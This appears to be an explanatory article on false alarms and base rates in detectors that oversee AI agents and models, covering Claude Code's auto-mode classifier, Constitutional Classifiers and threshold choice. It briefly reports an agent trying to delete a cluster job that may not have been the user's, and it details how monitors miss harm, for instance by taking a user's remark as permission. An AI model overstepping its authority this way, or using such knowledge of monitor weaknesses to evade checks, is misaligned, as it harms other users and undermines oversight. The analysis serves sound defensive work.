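# False alarms and alarm fatigue in anomaly and tamper detection for AI systems

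## Alarms, their two kinds of error, and why most alarms can be false

Organisations that deploy AI systems also run detectors, which are programs that examine what a system does, or the files and records behind it, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Some detectors look for anomalies, which are events that depart from a model of normal behaviour, whether or not they do any harm. Others look for tampering, meaning an unauthorised change to a model, its software, its records or its hardware. Any detector can raise an alarm over a harmless event (a false alarm) or fail to raise one during a harmful event (a miss). Developers usually report how often each error happens, but the people who receive the alarms care more about how many of them are real. Almost none may be real even when both error rates look small. Computer security researchers worked out why in the late 1990s, and their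 reasoning applies to AI systems almost unchanged.

One common kind of detector checks the actions of an AI agent, a language model that can run commands, edit files and fetch web pages for a user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Before a risky command runs, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and blocks the command if it looks destructive or goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the closest matching name on a cluster and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

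Other detectors check whether a model's behaviour has changed. An operator might put the same few hundred questions to a deployed model every night and compare the answers with a set recorded at release. If the model refuses far fewer requests than it did at release, the comparison raises an alarm. An attacker may have altered the model, or an engineer may have edited its standing instructions. An integrity check on model files is simpler. The operator computes a hash of the file that holds the model's weights (a short string that in practice changes whenever the file does), stores it somewhere safe, and later computes it again. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not that anyone tampered with it, since a colleague who installs a new version and forgets to update the stored hash will set off the same alarm.

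Some alarms only inform a person. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) presents a monitor that observes and scores an agent's runs but cannot stop them. Such an alarm has no effect until somebody reads it, so an operator could use an inexpensive detector to find failing runs and quietly discard them. The paper therefore recommends treating the stream of alarms as part of the audit trail. Other alarms act on their own. Claude Code's classifier stops the command and sends the refusal back to the agent, which then looks for a safer route. A person is brought in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. A false alarm from a monitor that only informs takes up a reviewer's time, while one that blocks a command interrupts legitimate work, though perhaps only briefly, since Anthropic says it results in a single retry.

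Operators can also combine blocking with review. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. Its network monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alarms over 578 days between December 2020 and July 2022. An automatic system handled 44.9% of them, for instance by blocking the address behind the alarm, which left about 13,800 alarms a day for a team of nine.

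### Four outcomes and the rates they give

An event is harmful or harmless, and the detector raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful event | Harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, so computing it requires only the right-hand column of the table. The miss rate is the share of harmful events that raise no alarm, so computing it requires only the left-hand column. Anyone with a set of labelled events can measure both without knowing the base rate, which is the share of all events that are harmful in the environment where the detector runs. Precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful events. Computing it requires the top row, which includes both columns, so precision changes with the base rate even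 if the detector stays the same.

Writers on detection often confuse these quantities. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested safety monitors for AI agents and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms fell on safe runs. They call this a high false-positive rate, the usual name for the false-alarm rate. But they divided by the number of alarms, not the number of safe runs, so they measured one minus precision. The monitors' precision was therefore roughly 42% to 61% on the benchmark data. Unsafe runs are probably far more common in that data than in ordinary use, where precision could be much lower than 42%. The monitors' false-alarm rates could also be much lower than 39%.

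*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how security teams sort their alarms, uses another denominator. It defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless *alarms* that an analyst labels malicious. This is a good thing to measure, but it describes the analyst's errors after the detector has raised an alarm. A "false-positive rate of 50%" might therefore mean any of these three things, which have very different consequences.

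The table's columns also need a definition, because precision depends on what counts as harmful. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alarms by cause. Only 1,114, about 0.01%, came from true attacks, which they defined as successful break-ins or attacks that did damage. Another 27.37% came from failed attacks. Security analysts call the next 48.91% benign triggers, meaning that the detector correctly matched its pattern but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity, such as a security test it had commissioned. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 23.72%. The system's precision is therefore 0.01% if only successful attacks count as harmful, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too.

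Benign triggers also explain why an engineer and an analyst can disagree about whether an alarm was false. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned practitioners in security centres and found that most of the alarms the practitioners called false positives were benign triggers. The engineer who wrote the rule can fairly object that it worked, but the event was harmless, so the alarm was false under the definitions above.

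### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines $N$ events. Write $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Then $bN$ of the events are harmful, and the detector catches a share $1-m$ of them, which makes $bN(1-m)$ true alarms. The other $(1-b)N$ events are harmless and produce $(1-b)Nf$ false alarms. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

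$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from the probability of the evidence given a cause to the probability of the cause given the evidence. Here the evidence is an alarm and the cause is a harmful event. The same rule applies to arguments about what a single alarm proves against a particular person.

When harm is rare, the factor $1-b$ is very close to 1, so true alarms outnumber false ones only if $f$ is smaller than $b(1-m)$. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be lower than the base rate, and lower still if the detector misses many harmful events. A false-alarm rate of 1% is excellent if one event in five is harmful, but far too high if only one in ten thousand is.

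People tend to get this wrong when they rely on intuition. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, illustrated the mistake with a medical test that comes out positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it, though most readers guess that the patient is very probably ill. Among a million people, 100 are ill, of whom 99 test positive, and 999,900 are healthy, of whom 9,999 test positive. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive are therefore ill. The mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because people who make it consider the test's accuracy but forget how rare the disease is.

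### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detectors

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this arithmetic to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson published an expanded version the following year as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector, which can be very good at recognising intrusions and still be unusable because it raises too many false alarms.

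He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging something a user or program did. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave, that each would affect ten records. Twenty records in a million would therefore relate to an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. He then put different error rates into the formula.

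| Share of intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Axelsson grouped a day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each. The site gets at most two real alarms a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 adds one false alarm a day, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 adds a hundred.

The difference between the rows explains the phrase "limiting factor". Going from 70% detection to perfect detection multiplies the true alarms by only about 1.4. The false-alarm rate can easily be a hundred or a thousand times higher in one detector than in another, and it applies to 50,000 times as many cases.

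Axelsson also used the theorem to calculate how likely an event is to be harmless when the detector raises no alarm. This probability is close to 100% for almost any detector, because 99.998% of the events were harmless to begin with. A high value is therefore little reassurance that a detector works, since even one that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

Axelsson's arithmetic is beyond dispute, but his demand for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 also depends on an assumption about people. He assumed that the site has one security officer, who probably has other duties and will stop taking alarms seriously once half or more of them turn out to be false. He based this on research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and acknowledged that nobody had done the experiments for computer security. Someone willing to check a hundred alarms a day to catch two intrusions can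 accept his arithmetic and still reject his standard.

Axelsson then compared this standard with test results that other researchers had published, using the most favorable figure wherever they gave a range. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors he plotted from one theoretical study, had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few systems came close to the standard. One of them, which looked for known signatures of attacks, had performed best in an evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency. Axelsson doubted that this result would carry over to real networks, because the harmless traffic in the evaluation hardly varied between training and testing. He concluded that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

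Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse. Faster computers write more records, and he saw no reason for intrusions to multiply at the same pace, so the base rate should fall. Ndichu and colleagues still count the base-rate constraint among the main drivers of alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response to alarms after many that needed no action. They cite the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured as a sign that the same imbalance persists. But that figure is a precision, the share of alarms that were real. It fits Axelsson's prediction of what happens when harm is rare, but it doesn't measure how rare harm was among all the events on the network. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) concludes from Axelsson's result that if false alarms are going to be this numerous, researchers should study them as closely as real ones.

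### A million actions a day

The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and that 100 of these are harmful. The detector checks every action with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, which are the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier. The first rate comes from 10,000 ordinary actions and the second from only 52 dangerous ones, so the miss rate is particularly uncertain.

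The detector catches 83 of the 100 harmful actions and misses 17. It also raises an alarm on 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 83 | 4,000 | 4,083 |
| **No alarm** | 17 | 995,900 | 995,917 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 83 divided by 4,083, or about 2%, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.6% of harmless actions. A person who investigated these alarms in random order would go through 49, on average, for each real one.

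In this example, a tenfold cut in false alarms would improve precision far more than eliminating misses. If the detector missed nothing, it would raise 100 true alarms among about 4,100, and precision would rise to 2.4%. If it missed as many as before but its false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to 0.04%, it would raise 83 true alarms and 400 false ones, and precision would rise to 17%. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the 999,900 harmless actions could produce only 83 alarms a day. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.008%, or one in 12,000, which is 48 times lower than the rate in the example.

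The alarms are still useful. An action picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, while one that raised an alarm has a 1 in 49 chance, roughly two hundred times higher. A reviewer who can examine only a small part of the day's actions should therefore start with the 4,083 that raised an alarm, even though any particular one is probably harmless.

Whether 2% is tolerable depends a good deal on what the alarm does. If each alarm goes to a person, 4,083 investigations a day would occupy a large department. If the alarm instead blocks the action and the agent tries something else, the result is 4,000 needless retries in a million actions, which most users might never notice.

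### When nobody knows the base rate

The example assumed a figure for how many actions are harmful, which nobody knows. A company can count its agents' actions but not how many are harmful, because if it could recognise all the harmful ones it wouldn't need a detector. Axelsson acknowledged this problem with his own figures, which he called subjective, and asked for later work to replace them with measurements.

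Holding the error rates fixed and changing the number of harmful actions best shows how much this matters.

| Harmful actions per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

The objection therefore weakens any single precision figure. Someone who is unsure about the base rate by a factor of a hundred is unsure about precision by nearly as much. A vendor can't claim that a detector "has a precision of 2%" in general, because precision depends on where the detector is used. But the general conclusion still holds fairly well. With these error rates, most alarms are real only if more than about 4,800 actions in a million are harmful, or roughly one in 210, and an operator who believed its own agents caused harm that often would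 presumably turn them off.

Researchers have responded to the problem by looking for other ways to judge a detector. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2005) compared precision, which they and Axelsson call the Bayesian detection rate, with measures such as expected cost, and described the advantages and disadvantages of each. Expected cost still depends on the base rate, because the expected number of costly errors depends on how many harmful events there are. *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems* acknowledges this dependence. It argues, against what it describes as common advice, that a detector's value depends on the costs of wrong decisions and how hostile its environment is, as well as on its achievable error rates.

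In principle, the operator could work out the base rate from the number of alarms, since the detector in the example would raise 4,000 alarms a day if there were no harmful actions and actually raises 4,083. In practice, that difference of 83 is far too small to use. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.41% instead of 0.40%, harmless actions alone would add about 100 alarms a day, which is more than the difference itself.

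Once a detector is running, the operator can investigate a random sample of its alarms thoroughly and count how many are real. This measures precision directly, without needing a base rate. When precision is low, it can take a lot of work to find a few real alarms, since a sample of 200 at 2% precision will contain about four. The method also depends on investigators being able to tell what caused an alarm. Yang and colleagues had to leave 23.72% of alarms unexplained after working through the categories with two of the centre's analysts, which suggests that investigators often can't. Not knowing the base rate is therefore mainly a problem for predictions made before deployment, although a sample of alarms will never include the real events that raised no alarm.

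### When attacks come in clusters

Another objection is that the calculation treats harmful events as evenly spread over the day. Attackers choose when to act, which is one reason Cárdenas and colleagues also analysed detectors against adversaries who adapt. A single break-in may consist of hundreds of harmful events within an hour.

In the million-action example, the average of 100 harmful actions a day could come from 29 days with none and one day with 3,000. Precision over the month would still be 2%, but it would not be 2% on any single day. On each of the 29 quiet days, all 4,000 alarms are false, so precision is zero. On the day of the attack, there are 2,490 true alarms and 3,988 false ones, so precision is 38%. The total number of alarms also rises from 4,000 to almost 6,500 that day, and an attentive operator should notice the increase without investigating any alarms.

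Something very similar happened at the supercomputing centre. Of the 1,114 alarms from true attacks, 1,101 came from one attack in November 2021, when somebody got into a server through a database account that had no password. The centre's network tool raised 17,839 alarms that day, and about 6% of them came from the attack, whereas true attacks accounted for 0.01% of alarms over the whole period. The compromised server produced 1,100 alarms within about four hours, while the average machine produced 0.14 in the same time. The attack was hard to find among individual alarms but stood out clearly in the totals for each machine. Even so, the first alarm came at 03:44 and an analyst did not recognise the attack until 07:11.

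Clustering was unusually helpful in that case. Of the other two attacks in the same period, one produced 12 alarms and the other produced one. Over the longer period from 2018 to 2022, the centre suffered 11 successful attacks, and in four of them the network tool raised no relevant alarm. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies a few files doesn't set off a cluster of alarms.

The objection raises the question of what to count, which specialists call the unit of analysis. *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* identifies this question and the base-rate fallacy as the two key obstacles to measuring detectors. Axelsson had already made a generous allowance for clustering by estimating ten records per intrusion. If he had assumed one record per intrusion, the base rate would have been ten times lower and the 66% in his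 table would have fallen to 17%. He admitted that he had somewhat skirted the issue by fixing the unit at ten records.

The choice can raise or lower precision. Suppose the million actions fall into 50,000 sessions of 20 actions each, and the 100 harmful actions make up five of those sessions. The base rate is still 1 in 10,000. If the operator investigates every session with at least one alarm, all five bad sessions will almost certainly be included. But a harmless session has 20 chances to set off a false alarm, and if these are independent, 7.7% of harmless sessions, or about 3,850, will set off at least one. Precision falls to 0.13%. If the operator instead investigates only sessions with three or more alarms, the bad sessions still qualify, but only three or four harmless ones do. Precision is then close to 60%, with the same detector and error rates.

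Requiring several alarms before anyone acts partly answers Axelsson's argument, because it lowers the false-alarm rate for the session as a whole, which is what he said a detector needs. But the calculation assumed that false alarms are independent, and real ones tend not to be. At the supercomputing centre, security tests by outside contractors accounted for 2.7 million alarms, and log entries for non-attack events, mostly failures in the logging system, accounted for more than 2.5 million. A harmless activity that sets off a detector once will often set it off repeatedly, so waiting for the third alarm does nothing to filter it out.

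Misses can cluster in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the command as dangerous but had then taken a remark by the user as permission for it. If it misreads a remark this way early in a session, it may let through every later dangerous command that seems to fall under the same permission. The estimate of "almost certainly" for the five bad sessions would then be much too optimistic.

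A low false-alarm rate per action can produce a much higher rate per session. At 0.4% per action, and again assuming independence, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the company's customers, included at least one refusal by the classifier. Anthropic offers the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But 10% is a flag rate, the share of all cases, harmful or harmless, that raise an alarm. Without a count of how many refusals were justified, it is compatible with nearly all of them being false.

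## Choosing when to sound the alarm

A detector's error rates are partly the operator's choice. Most detectors score each event by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful events but causes more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both missed events and false alarms requires a better detector.

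Consider again a company whose agents perform a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful actions follow one centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented. The curves overlap, so some harmless actions score higher than some harmful ones, and every threshold produces errors.

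| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 158,640 | 98 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 22,750 | 84 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 50% | 1,350 | 50 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 84% | 32 | 16 | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes 21,400 false alarms a day and lets through 34 more harmful actions. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

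### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every possible alarm threshold. The horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the share of harmful events that the detector catches, which is one minus the miss rate. At the bottom left, the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs to the right until it reaches the top right, where every event raises an alarm. A detector that scored events at random would trace the diagonal between these corners, while a good detector's curve bends far towards the top left.

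Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve, while changing the model or the information it receives can move the curve itself. Anthropic tried several versions of Claude Code's classifier and settled on one that reads the agent's commands and the user's messages. A version that also read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools did worse on a set of real dangerous actions. A version that read only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

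Neither axis depends on the base rate, which makes the curve convenient for comparing detectors but also easy to misread, because nearly all of it is unusable when harm is rare. If the company can tolerate 1,000 false alarms a day, it can only use thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which lie in the leftmost thousandth of the graph.

People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one. The invented detector has an area of 98.3%. So would a second detector that scored 96.6% of harmful actions above every harmless one and scored the rest at random. The second detector could catch about 97 of the day's 100 harmful actions with no false alarms, whereas the first raises almost 160,000 false alarms to catch about as many. It is more useful to compare how many harmful actions each detector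 catches at the same low false-alarm rate.

### Three rules for setting a threshold

One rule is to cap the false-alarm rate and catch as many harmful events as possible within the cap. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any cap, raising alarms on the events with the highest likelihood ratios gives the lowest possible miss rate. A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that score is if the event is harmful than if it is harmless. In the invented example, a score of 2 has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 and a score of 3 has one of 90. A cap of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, where the detector catches 46 of the 100 harmful actions.

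Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose thresholds this way for classifiers that stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers screen what users send to Anthropic's Claude models and what the models answer. The researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while staying within several caps. The false-alarm rate could rise over that of an unguarded model by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

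An operator can use this rule without knowing the base rate or how serious an error is. But the operator still has to choose the cap, and even 0.1%, which sounds strict, allows a precision of at most 9% when the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The rule also doesn't limit misses, so an operator could meet the cap and still let through half the harm, as in the example.

A second rule chooses the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an event is harmful, given its score. If the detector stays silent, the expected cost is $p$ times the cost of a miss. If it raises an alarm, the expected cost is $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm, assuming that the alarm prevents the harm and that a correct alarm costs nothing. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when the odds of harm, $p/(1-p)$, exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' theorem, those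 odds equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by $b/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the base rate. Rearranging gives the rule:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}} \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 9,999 divided by 1,000, or about 10, which corresponds to a score of 2.27 in the example. At that threshold, the detector catches 77 of the 100 harmful actions and raises about 11,700 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as one unit, the day's errors total about 34,900 units, compared with 38,600 at a threshold of 2 and 51,350 at a threshold of 3.

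At this best threshold, only about one alarm in 150 is real, far below Axelsson's standard of at least half. An action that only just raises an alarm is 99.9% likely to be harmless. The difference comes from his assumption about how people respond to false alarms. The formula gives the ten-thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, which is wrong if the officer stops reading alarms after the first hundred.

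The formula also depends heavily on a guess about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1 and the detector raises about 67,000 alarms a day. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 100 and the detector raises about 1,250 a day. Few operators could say with confidence which ratio is right for them.

Some common performance measures include an assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which their users may not notice. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI models that accept or reject software patches, reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted. A threshold that maximises this average has a likelihood-ratio cut-off of 1, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator who uses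 that threshold treats a miss as almost 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The study uses balanced accuracy only to describe performance. Its estimate of how many accepted patches would be correct relies on an assumed 16.7% share of wrong patches among those coming in, taken from a count of 6,973 existing patches.

The last rule sets the threshold by review capacity. If a team can investigate 200 alarms a day, it chooses the threshold at which the detector raises about 200, which in the example is a score of 3.58. About 28 of these alarms are real, and 72 harmful actions go through. The rule is easy to apply because alarms are easy to count, and it gives reviewers a queue they can finish. But the size of the team may have little to do with the harm at stake.

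The cost formula can reveal that problem. A score of 3.58 has a likelihood ratio of about 510, which makes it the best cut-off only if a miss costs about 20 times as much as a false alarm. If the company believes a miss costs 1,000 times as much, it should enlarge the team. About one in 20 of the actions just below the threshold is harmful, so if a false alarm costs one unit, investigating 20 more of these actions would cost 20 units and prevent a loss of about 1,000.

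An operator can also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a detector that watches a population of users, very few of them hackers. Acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper derives how long to wait after a signal before acting. The best policy is hard to implement, but in simulations a simpler, short-sighted version did better than several common policies, including acting after a fixed number of signals. Claude Code's limit on refusals is a fixed-number rule of this kind.

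### Cascades

With a single threshold, an operator must accept either many false alarms or many misses. A cascade eases this by running a lightweight detector on everything and a more careful one on whatever the first flags. A false alarm from the first detector leads only to a second check, so by the cost formula its threshold should be low. If both detectors must agree before an alarm is raised, adding the second can lower the false-alarm rate. It cannot lower the miss rate, because it never sees what the first let through, and it may raise that rate by dismissing real detections.

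Anthropic described such a cascade in March 2026, when it explained how Claude Code's auto mode approves commands without asking the user. Fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for damage, such as reading files or editing code inside the project. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers yes or no in a single token (the unit of text a model produces) and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a command, the same model checks the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second check needs less computation because the system can reuse most of what it computed for the first.

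| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real dangerous actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Filter and reasoning** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of the real dangerous actions the filter had caught. The 11% is rough, and it is based on a figure of 6.6% that doesn't match a whole number of the 52 cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic doesn't explain the mismatch.

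For the company with a million actions a day, the reasoning step would remove about 81,000 false alarms and let through about ten more harmful actions, or close to 7,800 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. If a false alarm only leads to a single retry, an operator who fears the deletion of a production database might prefer the fast filter alone. But false alarms have to be rare to stay that minor, because Claude Code hands control back to the user at the twentieth refusal in a session. A session of harmless actions would reach that point after about 235 checks at the fast filter's false alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 checks at the 0.4% rate with the reasoning step.

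Anthropic couldn't find a prompt change that reduced the remaining misses and did more good than harm. It later set a fixed rule for one category of action. According to the company, the classifier in auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to have agreed. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For this kind of harm, the rule prevents the classifier's usual error of mistaking a user's remark for permission, but it also blocks transfers the user wanted. Anthropic reports that after further changes, the miss rate on attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. It gives no new false-alarm rate, so some of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

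*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used cascades to stop users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early version, the first classifier needed a third as much compute per check as the second. It still accounted for 77% of the total compute because it checked all the traffic, while the second checked about a tenth.

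The researchers therefore replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing an answer. They estimate that for a model of 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier. Because the probe scores an answer as the model writes it, a single high score could stop a harmless answer, and a long answer creates hundreds of chances for that mistake. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging scores over 16 neighbouring tokens in training and using a similar running average in operation.

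When the probe's score passes its threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Combining them makes sense because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers found that the probe's and classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. In auto mode, by contrast, the reasoning step decides alone.

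Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally classifies real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 in every million exchanges.

The paper compares this 0.05% with 0.38% for the previous generation, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the difference as an 87% drop. But the two figures measure different things. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over an unguarded model, a net difference of about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged over a month by a system that covers more kinds of weapon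 and guards a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that figure to 0.05% is about a third.

| System | Extra computation, relative to older design | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Older design** | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| **One classifier for whole exchange** | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
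| **Cascade of two classifiers** | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then classifier** | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Even this comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different models, but it suggests that the final system mainly saved compute. It flagged slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs, used an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade, and resisted attack at least as well. Its lower jailbreak rate is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade.

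In its announcement, Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries. Nobody reports sorting the flagged queries into harmless and harmful ones, so the figure is the share of all queries that were flagged. When harmful queries are rare, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, even if every flagged query was harmless.

The table gives jailbreaks per attempt instead of a miss rate because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through and then use it again. A detector that stops 99% of a fixed set of attacks may therefore still fail completely against a patient attacker. How much work it takes to find a method that succeeds repeatedly matters more than that percentage.

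### What the alarm sets off

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless retries, and the base rate is still 1 in 10,000. If we put invented values for the harm of other needless responses into the formula, we get very different thresholds for the same detector.

| Response to alarm | Cost of false alarm, in retries | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | Probability of harm at cut-off | Harmful actions caught |
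|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retry** | 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 77% |
| **Refused answer** | 5 | 50 | 0.5% | 58% |
| **Stopped session** | 50 | 500 | 4.8% | 28% |
| **Closed account** | 5,000 | 50,000 | 83% | 2% |

At these costs, one suspicious action is almost never enough to close an account. The operator would need evidence from several actions, or a person's judgement, but could still block individual actions at a much lower threshold. A detector can have more than one threshold, so an operator can record events above a low score, block those above a higher one and reserve severe responses for the highest scores.

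In Claude Code, when a separate detector finds text in a web page or file that looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it adds a warning to what the agent reads, and the work continues. Claude Code refuses dangerous commands, and too many refusals end the process if no user is there to take over. The same false alarm can therefore disrupt an unattended overnight job much more than a session with a programmer at the keyboard.

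Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a classifier flags certain cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5, an older model answers instead. The user sees a notice and stays with the older model until they switch back. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer. Whether to raise an alarm also depends on how much harm a miss could cause. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back because Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous research than the stronger Claude Fable 5. The more capable Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's, so a virology question that Opus 5 answers may raise an alarm in Opus 5.5.

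A false alarm also does more harm if the user can't see it. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic hid the safeguards that limited the model's help with developing frontier language models. A user who got a worse answer had no reason to rephrase the question or try another model. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make these safeguards visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the safeguards.

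### Sensitive detectors and quiet ones

The argument for a sensitive detector is strongest when a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic used this argument to defend Fable 5's original biology filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing many were legitimate. Blocked queries went to a less capable model, while a miss might help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

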